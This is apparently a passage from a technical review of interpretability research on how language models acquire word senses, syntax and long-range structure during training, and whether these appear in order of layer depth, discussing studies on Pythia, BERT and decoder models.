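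Ablating the head at every checkpoint shows when the model starts to depend on it, but not whether the model needed it in order to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares this problem to the human tailbone. A structure could form early and lose its purpose, yet become so entangled with other parts that removing it still does damage. To test its role in learning, researchers have to prevent it from forming during training.

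### Heads that attend to the clue

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help separate word senses. They used 504 pairs of short English sentences that differ in one modifier, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the noun's meanings are related in each pair. The original collection also has ambiguous verbs, as in "broke the promise", but Rivière and Trott left these out because the clue comes after the verb, and a decoder can't use later words when it processes the verb.

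At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the noun's two hidden states, then computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explain. In the fully trained models, the best layer's $R^2$ was 0.15 in Pythia-14M (14 million parameters), 0.524 in the 410M model and 0.598 in the 6.9B model, the highest of all. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 0.64. Size helped much less beyond 410M parameters, since the 410M model already reached 92 percent of the 12B model's score with about 3 percent of its parameters.

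The scores jumped near steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By the second jump, only 1.4 percent of the way through training, Pythia-14M was close to its final score, but larger models continued to improve.

In two of Pythia-14M's 24 heads, attention from the noun to the modifier rose along with $R^2$. Both heads are in layer 3, and Rivière and Trott call them (3,1) and (3,2). By the end of training, an average of 76 percent of head (3,2)'s attention at the noun went to the modifier. Across the two models Rivière and Trott studied in detail, changes in a head's attention explained up to 77 percent of the variation in $R^2$ during training, but in Pythia-14M the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85 percent.

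A head that always attends to the previous token would also attend to "marinated" in these sentences. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three controls:

| Test | Head (3,1) | Head (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the modifier than to previous tokens in general | yes, but not at the end of training | yes, also at the end |
| Words inserted, as in "friendly sort of lamb" | still attends to "friendly" | attends mostly to "of" |
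| Clue is a verb or noun, as in "swung the bat" | little attention, except perhaps to nouns near step 1,000 | little attention |

Head (3,2) looks like a previous-token head that gives extra weight to modifiers. It passed the first control, but so would a head that favoured any adjective before a noun, because that control compares the modifier with previous tokens of every kind. Other heads, mostly in layer 6, attended to verbs that settle the meaning, and a largely separate group attended to nouns. The small model therefore seems to have no general head for disambiguation. The 410M model has better candidates, with eleven heads that passed the first control. One of these, head 14 in layer 1, also attended to the clue after an insertion or a change in its part of speech.

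For the ablation, Rivière and Trott set a head's query and key matrices to zero, so that it could no longer attend to words based on their content. In layer 3 of Pythia-14M, this lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than the same change to other heads in the layer, a loss of about a fifth of the original score. When they instead reset the matrices to their values at step 1, the loss was 0.05, or about a third. The loss appeared near step 1,000, when the heads' attention had started to rise. Head (3,1) mattered more early in training and head (3,2) more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". These heads therefore contribute to an ability that is weak in this model even without ablation.

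In the 410M model, Rivière and Trott ablated the six heads with the best combined score from the earlier tests. Compared with ablating control heads, the extra loss of fit to the ratings averaged only about 0.001 across layers, and there was none at layer 24, where the model's distances fit the ratings best. Rivière and Trott suspect redundancy, since this model has 384 heads and several may supply the same information. Another possibility is that the six heads matter little for these sentences, because the score rewarded consistent attention across many kinds of sentences. Ablating similar heads in progressively larger groups could separate the two explanations. If the heads are redundant, the damage should rise sharply once few are left.

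Nine other training runs of Pythia-14M, with different random starting weights, showed jumps at similar steps. The location of the head that attended most to the clue varied more, with layer 3 in about half of these runs and layer 4 in the others.

Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads specialize in ambiguous words or combine modifiers with nouns in general. If they do the latter, they should attend equally in "marinated lamb" and "marinated pork", which have the same form, although only "lamb" is ambiguous. One result suggests this more general role. Pythia-14M learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" in the same period, and the strength of this preference predicted $R^2$ better than the training step did. But this again shows only that the changes happened at the same time, and measuring the heads' attention to unambiguous nouns would give more direct evidence.

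### Preventing syntactic attention

Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had intervened in BERT's training. They trained the model from random weights and measured how well its attention weights matched the grammatical links between words, using the method that had identified BERT's object head. The match improved abruptly around step 20,000, when BERT's prediction loss began to fall steeply. Accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP rose soon afterwards, before the loss levelled off.

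To test whether the second change depended on the first, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$D(i)$ contains the words that attach to word $i$ in the dependency tree, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further:

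| Syntactic attention during training | Prediction loss | GLUE (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Rewarded | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

BERT's grammatical accuracy seems to depend more on syntactic attention than on the general quality of the model. Suppressing this attention made BERT worse on all three measures, so the lower BLiMP score could just reflect a weaker model. That is less likely given the second row, where rewarding syntactic attention harmed the loss and the GLUE score far more, yet BLiMP accuracy stayed at 74 percent.

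Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong for BLiMP as a whole. Guessing gives 50 percent, so a model that scores 67 percent has learned a good deal of grammar, and they acknowledge that BERT eventually represents some of it in other ways. The penalty also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general, because many dependency links join them. Penalising attention between equally many syntactically unrelated word pairs at the same distances would show how much of the loss in accuracy is specific to grammar.

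The last row shows that brief suppression did no harm and even lowered the loss slightly, although this advantage disappeared in longer runs. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. BERT normally learns a simple grammatical strategy early, they argue, and this keeps it from learning other useful patterns. Around step 6,000, the suppressed model began reducing its loss in another way. If the researchers removed the penalty only after this point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred. Syntactic attention therefore has to develop before a certain stage of training, which a test on the finished model could not have revealed.

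### Tree-based rules after long training

BERT's accuracy on BLiMP rose soon after its syntactic attention did. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer delay in small transformers trained on a single task at a time.

In one task, the model turns statements into questions. From "The dog will bark at the cat that can swim", it should produce "Will the dog bark at the cat that can swim?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right answer, and so does moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The training sentences fit both rules, but the rules give different answers on test sentences such as "The dog that can swim will bark". The rule based on word order moves "can" to the front, while the rule based on the tree correctly moves "will".

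In a second task, the model changes sentences from the past to the present tense. For "The keys to the cabinet rattled", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write "rattles" instead of "rattle".

Both models soon handled new sentences of the familiar types correctly, but their average accuracy on the test sentences was still below 40 percent for questions and below 50 percent for tense. With much longer training, it rose to nearly 90 percent for questions and nearly 80 percent for tense. Earlier studies concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the tree-based rules, but their training stopped once accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off. The question test checks only the first word, which is enough to distinguish the two rules but doesn't show that the rest of the question is correct.

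Murty and colleagues also trained models with 2 to 10 layers, with ten runs for each depth, and found that models of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the tree-based rules. They then measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each model, and the most successful depth scored highest. But the best-fitting trees came close to the correct grammar in all the models, including those that failed the test. A model with tree-like internal structure may therefore still fail to apply a tree-based rule to new sentences.

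The models that showed this delay saw the same 100,000 examples many times, and none of the examples ruled out the simpler rule. Ordinary text contains sentences that do, so the delay doesn't mean that large language models learn grammar late. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied the training data and found that centre-embedded clauses, like the one in "The dog that can swim will bark", lead models to the tree-based rule. Simpler data encouraged rules based on word order. With an intermediate amount of complexity or variety, a model could switch back and forth between the two kinds of rule during training, and runs that differed only in their random seeds could reach different rules.

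### Agreement after the model has learned it

Models trained on natural text learn subject–verb agreement early. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked it through one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. They counted a pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both. At step 512, every model preferred singular verbs after almost any subject, so each got less than 2 percent of the pairs right. The median for the ten Pythia-410M runs was 96.9 percent by step 2,000 and 91.7 percent at the end of training.

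The components behind this behaviour continued to change. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject by their estimated support for the right verb, then used interventions to find how many were needed to control at least half of the agreement effect. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back at 41 by step 50,000. Across most runs, the trend was still towards fewer neurons.

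The attention heads changed as well. At first, two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head two layers below had become the most important. None of the 11 runs had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. As with heads (3,1) and (3,2) in Pythia-14M, the model's behaviour stayed fairly stable while the heads responsible for it changed. A finished model's circuit for agreement may therefore differ a good deal from the one it first learned.

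In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to one attention head and 18 neurons. Swapping their activations between singular and plural sentences moved the model's preference 83 percent of the way toward the other verb form, and 82 percent in sentences from Wikipedia. The ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, as do most of the noun features in Pythia-70M. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and built this circuit for only one model. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the information.

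### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Following features through training is harder than following heads, because a head keeps its position in the network. Separate SAEs for two checkpoints number their features differently and find partly different ones, so there is no simple way to tell which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through each checkpoint $c$ and combined the hidden states $x_c$ into one set of feature activations:

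$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints together, plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i \, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^c \rVert$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector, $W_{\text{dec},i}^c$, for each checkpoint $c$. If this vector is almost zero at an early checkpoint and long at a later one, the feature probably developed in between.

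To find the features that matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much removing each one would weaken the preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all checkpoints. Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 would become shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are some of the features in the middle layer of Pythia-1B, with the amount of training text at each checkpoint:

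| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model relies on particular tokens first and on grammatical categories later. Accuracy on agreement had passed 90 percent by 4 billion training tokens, so the preposition feature became important after the behaviour had largely settled. The feature may help with attractors, because a noun right after a preposition is usually not the subject. The feature for "man" doesn't fit a steady progression, since its share nearly vanishes and then returns.

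The shares don't measure absolute size, so a share of 0.99 can be nearly all of a modest effect. The researchers also named the features from their top examples, which carries the risks that Bolukbasi and colleagues had demonstrated in BERT. The activations also depend on all the checkpoints together, so a feature that only the finished model can compute can still be used to reconstruct the early model's state. This makes the early model look more similar to the late one. Calculating the activations from one checkpoint at a time would show how much this matters.

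Early in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features responded to only one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English. By the end, languages written in the Latin script shared more of their most important agreement features. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those concerned punctuation.

Other studies also found much of the change near the beginning of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones form later. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and Sikimić (2026) reported that features in two Pythia models appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards.

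*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a model's weights instead of its hidden states. It fitted one dictionary to the output matrix at 32 checkpoints, so each feature describes how the rows for a group of tokens changed together. In the Pythia models, this matrix reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600. Broad categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals, became readable from its rows in the same period.

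This makes it harder to date when a model learns subject-verb agreement, because the model can express what its hidden states contain only through the output matrix. When He and colleagues applied the output matrix from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden state from the same step, after "The keys to the cabinet", "is" scored higher than "are". With the matrix from the end of training, the same hidden state gave "are" the higher score. Using linear probes, they could also detect the subject's number in the hidden states before the model chose the right verb. They then trained small models of their own and found that raising the learning rate for the output matrix alone closed this gap sooner, though they trained only one model per setting.

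Accuracy in Yao and colleagues' test may therefore rise only after the hidden states have begun to encode number. Rivière and Trott's estimates of when word-sense representations form don't have this problem, because they use cosine distances computed directly from the hidden states.

### When induction heads form

Researchers know more about when induction heads form than about the timing of other mechanisms that can reach far back in a text. These heads continue repeated phrases. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the same window, the models' use of context improved sharply and the training loss showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The later model did worse when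 a token was followed by a different token than it had been earlier in the text, which is consistent with copying the earlier continuation.

In Pythia, the scores for word senses and agreement rise between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. These token counts are not strictly comparable with those from Olsson and colleagues, who used their own models. Still, the changes happen so close together that we can't tell from their timing which structure depends on which.

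A shared cause is also possible. Olsson and colleagues checked that the change in their models did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, and some of their small models also went through it when trained on a different dataset. The jumps in Pythia are harder to separate from the training schedule. In the small models that He and colleagues trained on Pythia's data in the same order, the learning rate normally rises over the first 1,430 steps. If the same is true of the original Pythia models, the rise ends between the two jumps that Rivière and Trott found.

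*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier evidence that induction heads form very early in training in models of any size, provided the models have at least two layers and several heads. The best evidence that these heads improve models' use of context comes from Olsson and colleagues, who found that altering the keys helped one-layer models use context and made the improvement come earlier in deeper models. Intervening during training also changed when syntactic attention emerged in BERT.

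Experiments on artificial data show in more detail how induction heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three parts of the mechanism that interact to produce the sudden change. The timing of the change depended on properties of the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them together form an induction head, and the loss drops as they grow. The head formed slightly faster without the other 16.

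These studies do not establish when retrieval heads form, or when models develop the labels that bind names to facts. Induction heads appear early and can copy a phrase across a long stretch of text, but their appearance doesn't show when a model learns to answer a question about a distant passage.

Whether models learn short-range relations before long-range ones depends partly on the data. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on sequences generated from artificial trees, in which words further apart are related only through higher levels of the tree. The encoders learned these relations one level at a time, from the shortest distances to the longest. But *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) finds that transformers can learn random grammars in a single step when the grammars are sparse.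 The time this takes grows with the square root of the vocabulary size.

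## Whether the three kinds of structure appear in order of depth

During training, Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders learned short-range relations before long-range ones. According to a similar claim about trained models, early layers determine word meanings, middle layers the grammar of sentences, and late layers the relations across longer stretches of text. Yun and colleagues' three levels of BERT features suggest this order, although their scores did not place long-range features deeper than sentence patterns. The best-known support for the claim comes from earlier probing studies.

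### The pipeline in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, roles and references. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They trained probes on eight tasks. For "Ann lent Bob her lamp", these include labelling "lent" as a verb, marking "lamp" as its object, recognising "Ann" as a person, identifying Ann as the lender, and linking "her" to "Ann". Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

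Their first measure lets the probe read a mixture of all $L$ layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The probe learns the mixing weights $s_\ell$, which add up to one, along with the task. If the weights are 0.2 on layer 4, 0.5 on layer 12 and 0.3 on layer 20, the centre of gravity is 12.8.

The second measure uses a series of probes. The first has access only to the starting vectors, and each later one can read one more layer. The gain $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in the score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

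$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

If a score rises by 15 points at layer 1, by 5 more at layer 5, and not at all elsewhere, the expected layer is $(15 \times 1 + 5 \times 5)/20 = 2$.

Tenney and colleagues found the same order on both measures: parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, which links expressions for the same person or thing. But the depths differed greatly between the two measures. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. The researchers suggest that the score rises early because simple cues are enough for many examples, and that hard examples need later layers. The 12-layer BERT showed roughly the same order at similar relative depths.

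Researchers still claim that the three kinds of structure appear in order of depth. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* describes lower layers as specialising in word forms and local syntax, and higher layers in longer-range relations such as coreference. It also cites work in which a measure of surprise typically rose in earlier layers for grammatical errors than for errors of meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax is encoded before semantics, and its own geometric methods partly confirm that order.

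Even if this order is right, it differs somewhat from the order of words, sentences and long spans. None of the eight tasks involves identifying which sense of a word is meant. In 2018, Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's first hidden layer was better for parts of speech and its second for word senses, so "word-level" information need not all come first. Tenney and colleagues also studied structure within sentences. Linking "her" to "Ann" spans much less text than completing the name of a footbridge mentioned five paragraphs earlier.

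### What an average layer hides

Two tasks can have different expected layers even when most of their improvement comes from the same layer. The task with an expected layer of 2 gained 15 of its 20 points at layer 1. A task that also gained 15 points at layer 1, but gained its other 5 at layer 21, would have an expected layer of 6. A task that gained equally from all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though layers 12 and 13 contributed no more than the others.

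Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that such effects could account for much of the published order. In Tenney and colleagues' results for the larger BERT, every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer. The tasks with late averages also had the gains spread most evenly over the layers.

Niu and colleagues calculated how closely several measures followed the traditional order of the tasks:

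| Measure from the 24-layer BERT | Correlation with pipeline order |
|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 |
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.869 |
| Tendency of the largest gains to come early | −0.793 |

The second correlation is not statistically significant, so the second of the two original measures supports the pipeline much less than the first. The third row shows that later tasks had more scattered gains. The last row uses only the rank of each layer's gain, because Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers, which give an order but not a quantity. By this measure, later tasks still tended to have their largest gains deeper in the model. But with only eight tasks, the difference between −0.869 and −0.793 is too small to show whether depth or spread matters more. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better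 than an arrangement in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers.

They also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, the source of a much-quoted summary that places surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The study tested the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks. The best layers were 3 and 4 for the two surface tasks (such as estimating sentence length); 6, 7 and 9 for the three syntactic tasks; and 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the five semantic tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.596 between the tasks' best layers and their levels. Without the surface tasks, it fell to 0.269.

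Choosing a best layer can also exaggerate small differences. In identifying a sentence's tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Niu and colleagues therefore built GridLoc, a probe that learns which layers and words to read for each sentence. They ran it with 20 random seeds and recorded results after each of 30 rounds of training. Tau was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 for syntax and semantics alone.

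The task labels weaken this last result. Three of the five "semantic" tasks concern tense, the number of the subject and the number of the object, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammatical. If so, their overlap with syntactic tasks is unsurprising. Performance on one of the other two, spotting a word that has been replaced with an unsuitable one, was best at layer 12. So the results are good evidence against sharp boundaries in BERT, but weaker evidence that meaning and grammar appear at the same depth.

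GridLoc also found variation within a single task. For most tasks, the probe relied on the same word at every layer, such as the verb when identifying tense. But when it estimated the depth of the syntax tree, it relied on prepositions mainly around layer 3 and on nouns around layer 7. A strict pipeline would put both at the same level, because both are parts of speech. The layer the probe relied on most also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation between 0.6 and 2.4 layers depending on the task.

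### When difficulty passes for depth

Tasks differ in difficulty as well as in kind. Linking an adjective to the next word is easier than linking a subject to a verb ten words later, so a task whose dataset has many distant pairs will seem to be handled in deeper layers.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this on the 12-layer BERT. They trained probes on all of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks except parts of speech, then sorted the test examples by the distance between the first and last word that each label concerned. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer distances.

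This can reverse an order. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while names have 4 and 7. Dependencies come earlier at either length. But if 90 percent of the dependencies are long and 90 percent of the names are short, names come earlier on average, at 4.3 compared with 5.7 for dependencies. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT when they compared dependencies at least 9 tokens long with names 3 to 5 tokens long. Within every range of lengths, dependencies came before names, as in the traditional pipeline.

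Changing the mixture of lengths could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks. That is many for a supposedly fixed sequence, but seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so length does not explain everything. The order of two tasks is informative only when their examples have similar lengths, and even then the tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

These results give some support to a link between distance and depth. Attention can reach any visible token in any layer, so a longer dependency does not require more layers in principle. It may need them in practice because there are more words in between that could be mistaken for the target. However, most of the dependencies here span only a few words, and the trend may not continue across paragraphs.

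Individual sentences also depart from the average order. Tenney and colleagues probed the 12-layer BERT on "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role label identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, meaning beaten. The name label changed from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. Semantic roles come later than name labels in the average order, but here the role may have helped to settle the name label. However, each layer had its own separately trained probe, so the change shows at which layers the information became readable, not that BERT revised an earlier answer.

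### Stages in decoder models

A decoder has to predict the next token at every position, which gives its late layers a different job from those of an encoder. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages for decoders, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

1. The first layers combine nearby tokens, for example the pieces of one word or a first name and a surname.
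2. Up to about the middle, the model builds features of the text.
3. From about the middle on, it turns these features into predictions of the next token.
4. The last layers remove unsuitable candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

Some of the evidence is direct. In early layers, a larger share of attention went to the previous five tokens. Using the logit lens, Lad and colleagues found that the provisional predictions moved little towards the final ones in the first half of the models. "Prediction neurons", which make particular groups of tokens more likely, began to appear around the midpoint. Their number peaked about 85 percent of the way through the layers. Near the end, neurons that make tokens less likely outnumbered them.

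Lad and colleagues also say that features within the second stage progress from syntax to meaning, but they base this on earlier studies. They call the boundaries between stages fuzzy, and their curves are averages over a million tokens of varied text, so the curve for any one kind of token may differ.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?* describes experiments that deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer ruined the predictions, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well, and swapping did less harm than deleting. This suggests that the exact order of neighbouring layers is not very important in the middle of a model. If each layer needed the finished result of the one below, these changes would probably have done more damage. The layers might still follow a looser sequence, because a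 swap moves each layer by only one place and would leave stages of six or eight layers largely intact.

The four stages match the claimed order of words, sentences and long spans only at the beginning. If early attention is mostly local, a clue right before an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb", could help settle its sense in early layers, while a clue several sentences back might not help until later layers. The later stages concern prediction rather than distance. After "The keys to the old", the last layers have to predict a next word such as "cabinet", so they may represent "old" less clearly than earlier layers do. Earlier layers may already have used a property that becomes harder to read near the end of a decoder.

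### The dip in the middle for word senses

Scott and colleagues found that the contexts of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers of three decoders. In a more recent study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used SemCor, a collection of texts with a sense label for each word, to train a linear probe at each layer of Gemma 3 12B to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses. In both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, the probe performed worst at about the same middle depth. Its performance partly recovered later, but was no better in the late layers than in the early ones.

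Their study is mainly about lexicality, the influence of a text's particular words as opposed to its meaning. One test compares "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase, "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and with a sentence that replaces "inside" with "outside". A layer passes if its representations of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Shared words caused errors throughout the models. When the researchers averaged the states of all the tokens in a sentence, performance often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered.

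Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Identifying the token was easy in the earliest layers, hardest in the middle, somewhat easier later, and harder again near the end. Scores on several tests of sentence meaning, including classification and retrieval, also dipped in the middle, though scores on clustering and reranking did not. They place the dip at about 40 to 60 percent of the depth and describe it as a transition in which both word form and meaning are hard to read.

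The result for word senses may partly repeat the result for tokens. Most of the 1,000 sense labels fit only one word or a few synonyms, so a probe that can identify the word "bank" can rule out nearly all of them. It can then do fairly well by choosing the word's most common sense. This strategy fails more often when the token is harder to identify, even if riverbanks and financial banks remain just as easy to tell apart. A probe that chooses only among the senses of a given word would show how much of the dip is due to meaning rather than word identity.

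Larger distances are also compatible with a less accurate probe. Imagine that each hidden state is one number, and that there are two uses of each sense:

| Layer | Uses of sense A | Uses of sense B | Average distance between senses | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.6, 1.8 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Middle | 0, 6 | 3, 9 | 4.5 | 75% |

In the middle layer, the senses are much further apart on average, but so are uses of the same sense, and no single threshold separates A from B. Scott and colleagues did not measure the distance between uses of one sense in unrelated sentences, so the distances they report could rise without the senses becoming easier to separate.

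Ma and colleagues did include such uses, and their results for recent decoders fit the Gemma probe better. Their measure of sense separation peaked well before the middle layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but much later in GPT-2. The apparent conflict therefore comes partly from comparing raw distances with a measure of how well the senses separate, and probably partly from differences between models.

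The words and labels differ too. Scott and colleagues mostly used short sentences written to contrast two clearly different meanings, while SemCor uses the fine distinctions of WordNet. SemCor's words also come from ordinary sentences, where the clue to a word's meaning often comes after it. A decoder cannot use later words at any layer, which would lower the whole curve but would not by itself create a dip. Running both measures on the same words in Gemma would show whether the distances and the probe still give different results.

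### Depths side by side

The table gives relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. A dash means the study has no evidence on that kind of structure. What the numbers measure depends on the method. For distances and most probes, they give the layer with the best score. For interventions, they show where a change affected the output. For dictionary learning, the value for word senses is the layer where "left" as a verb became separable, and the range for sentence patterns covers the layers where most top examples first fitted the pattern. The dictionary-learning value for distant text is only the layer of the printed examples.

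| Method | Study | Model | Word senses | Sentence patterns | Distant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning | Yun and colleagues | BERT base | 0.33 | 0.33–0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Minegishi and colleagues | GPT-2 small | specificity rises from 0.50 | – | – |
| Distance | Scott and colleagues | three decoders | middle layers | – | – |
| Distance, compared with same-sense uses | Ma and colleagues | BERT base | 0.58 | – | – |
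| | | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | – | – |
| | | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.21 | – | – |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | – | – |
| Distance, compared with human ratings | Rivière and Trott | Pythia-410M | 1.00 | – | – |
| Linear probe | Rizwan and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | dip at middle depth | – | – |
| Structural probe | Hewitt and Manning | BERT base | – | 0.58 | – |
| | | BERT large | – | 0.63 | – |
| Sentence-level probes | Jawahar and colleagues | BERT base | – | 0.50–0.75 | – |
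| Intervention on agreement | Solinsky and Pakhomov | Pythia-70M | – | first to last layer | – |
| Intervention on filler-gap sentences | Kumon and Yanaka | Pythia-1B | – | 0.50 and 0.63 | – |
| Intervention on lookbacks | Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | – | – | 0.43–0.70 |

Only the dictionary-learning study covers all three kinds of structure in one model, and it gives no measured peak for distant text. The values for word senses range from 0.21 to 1.00, which includes every peak for sentence patterns. The lookbacks connect facts across several sentences, but they occur at about the same relative depth as the heads for filler-gap sentences. A fair test of the order would need one model, one method and examples of similar difficulty for all three kinds of structure.
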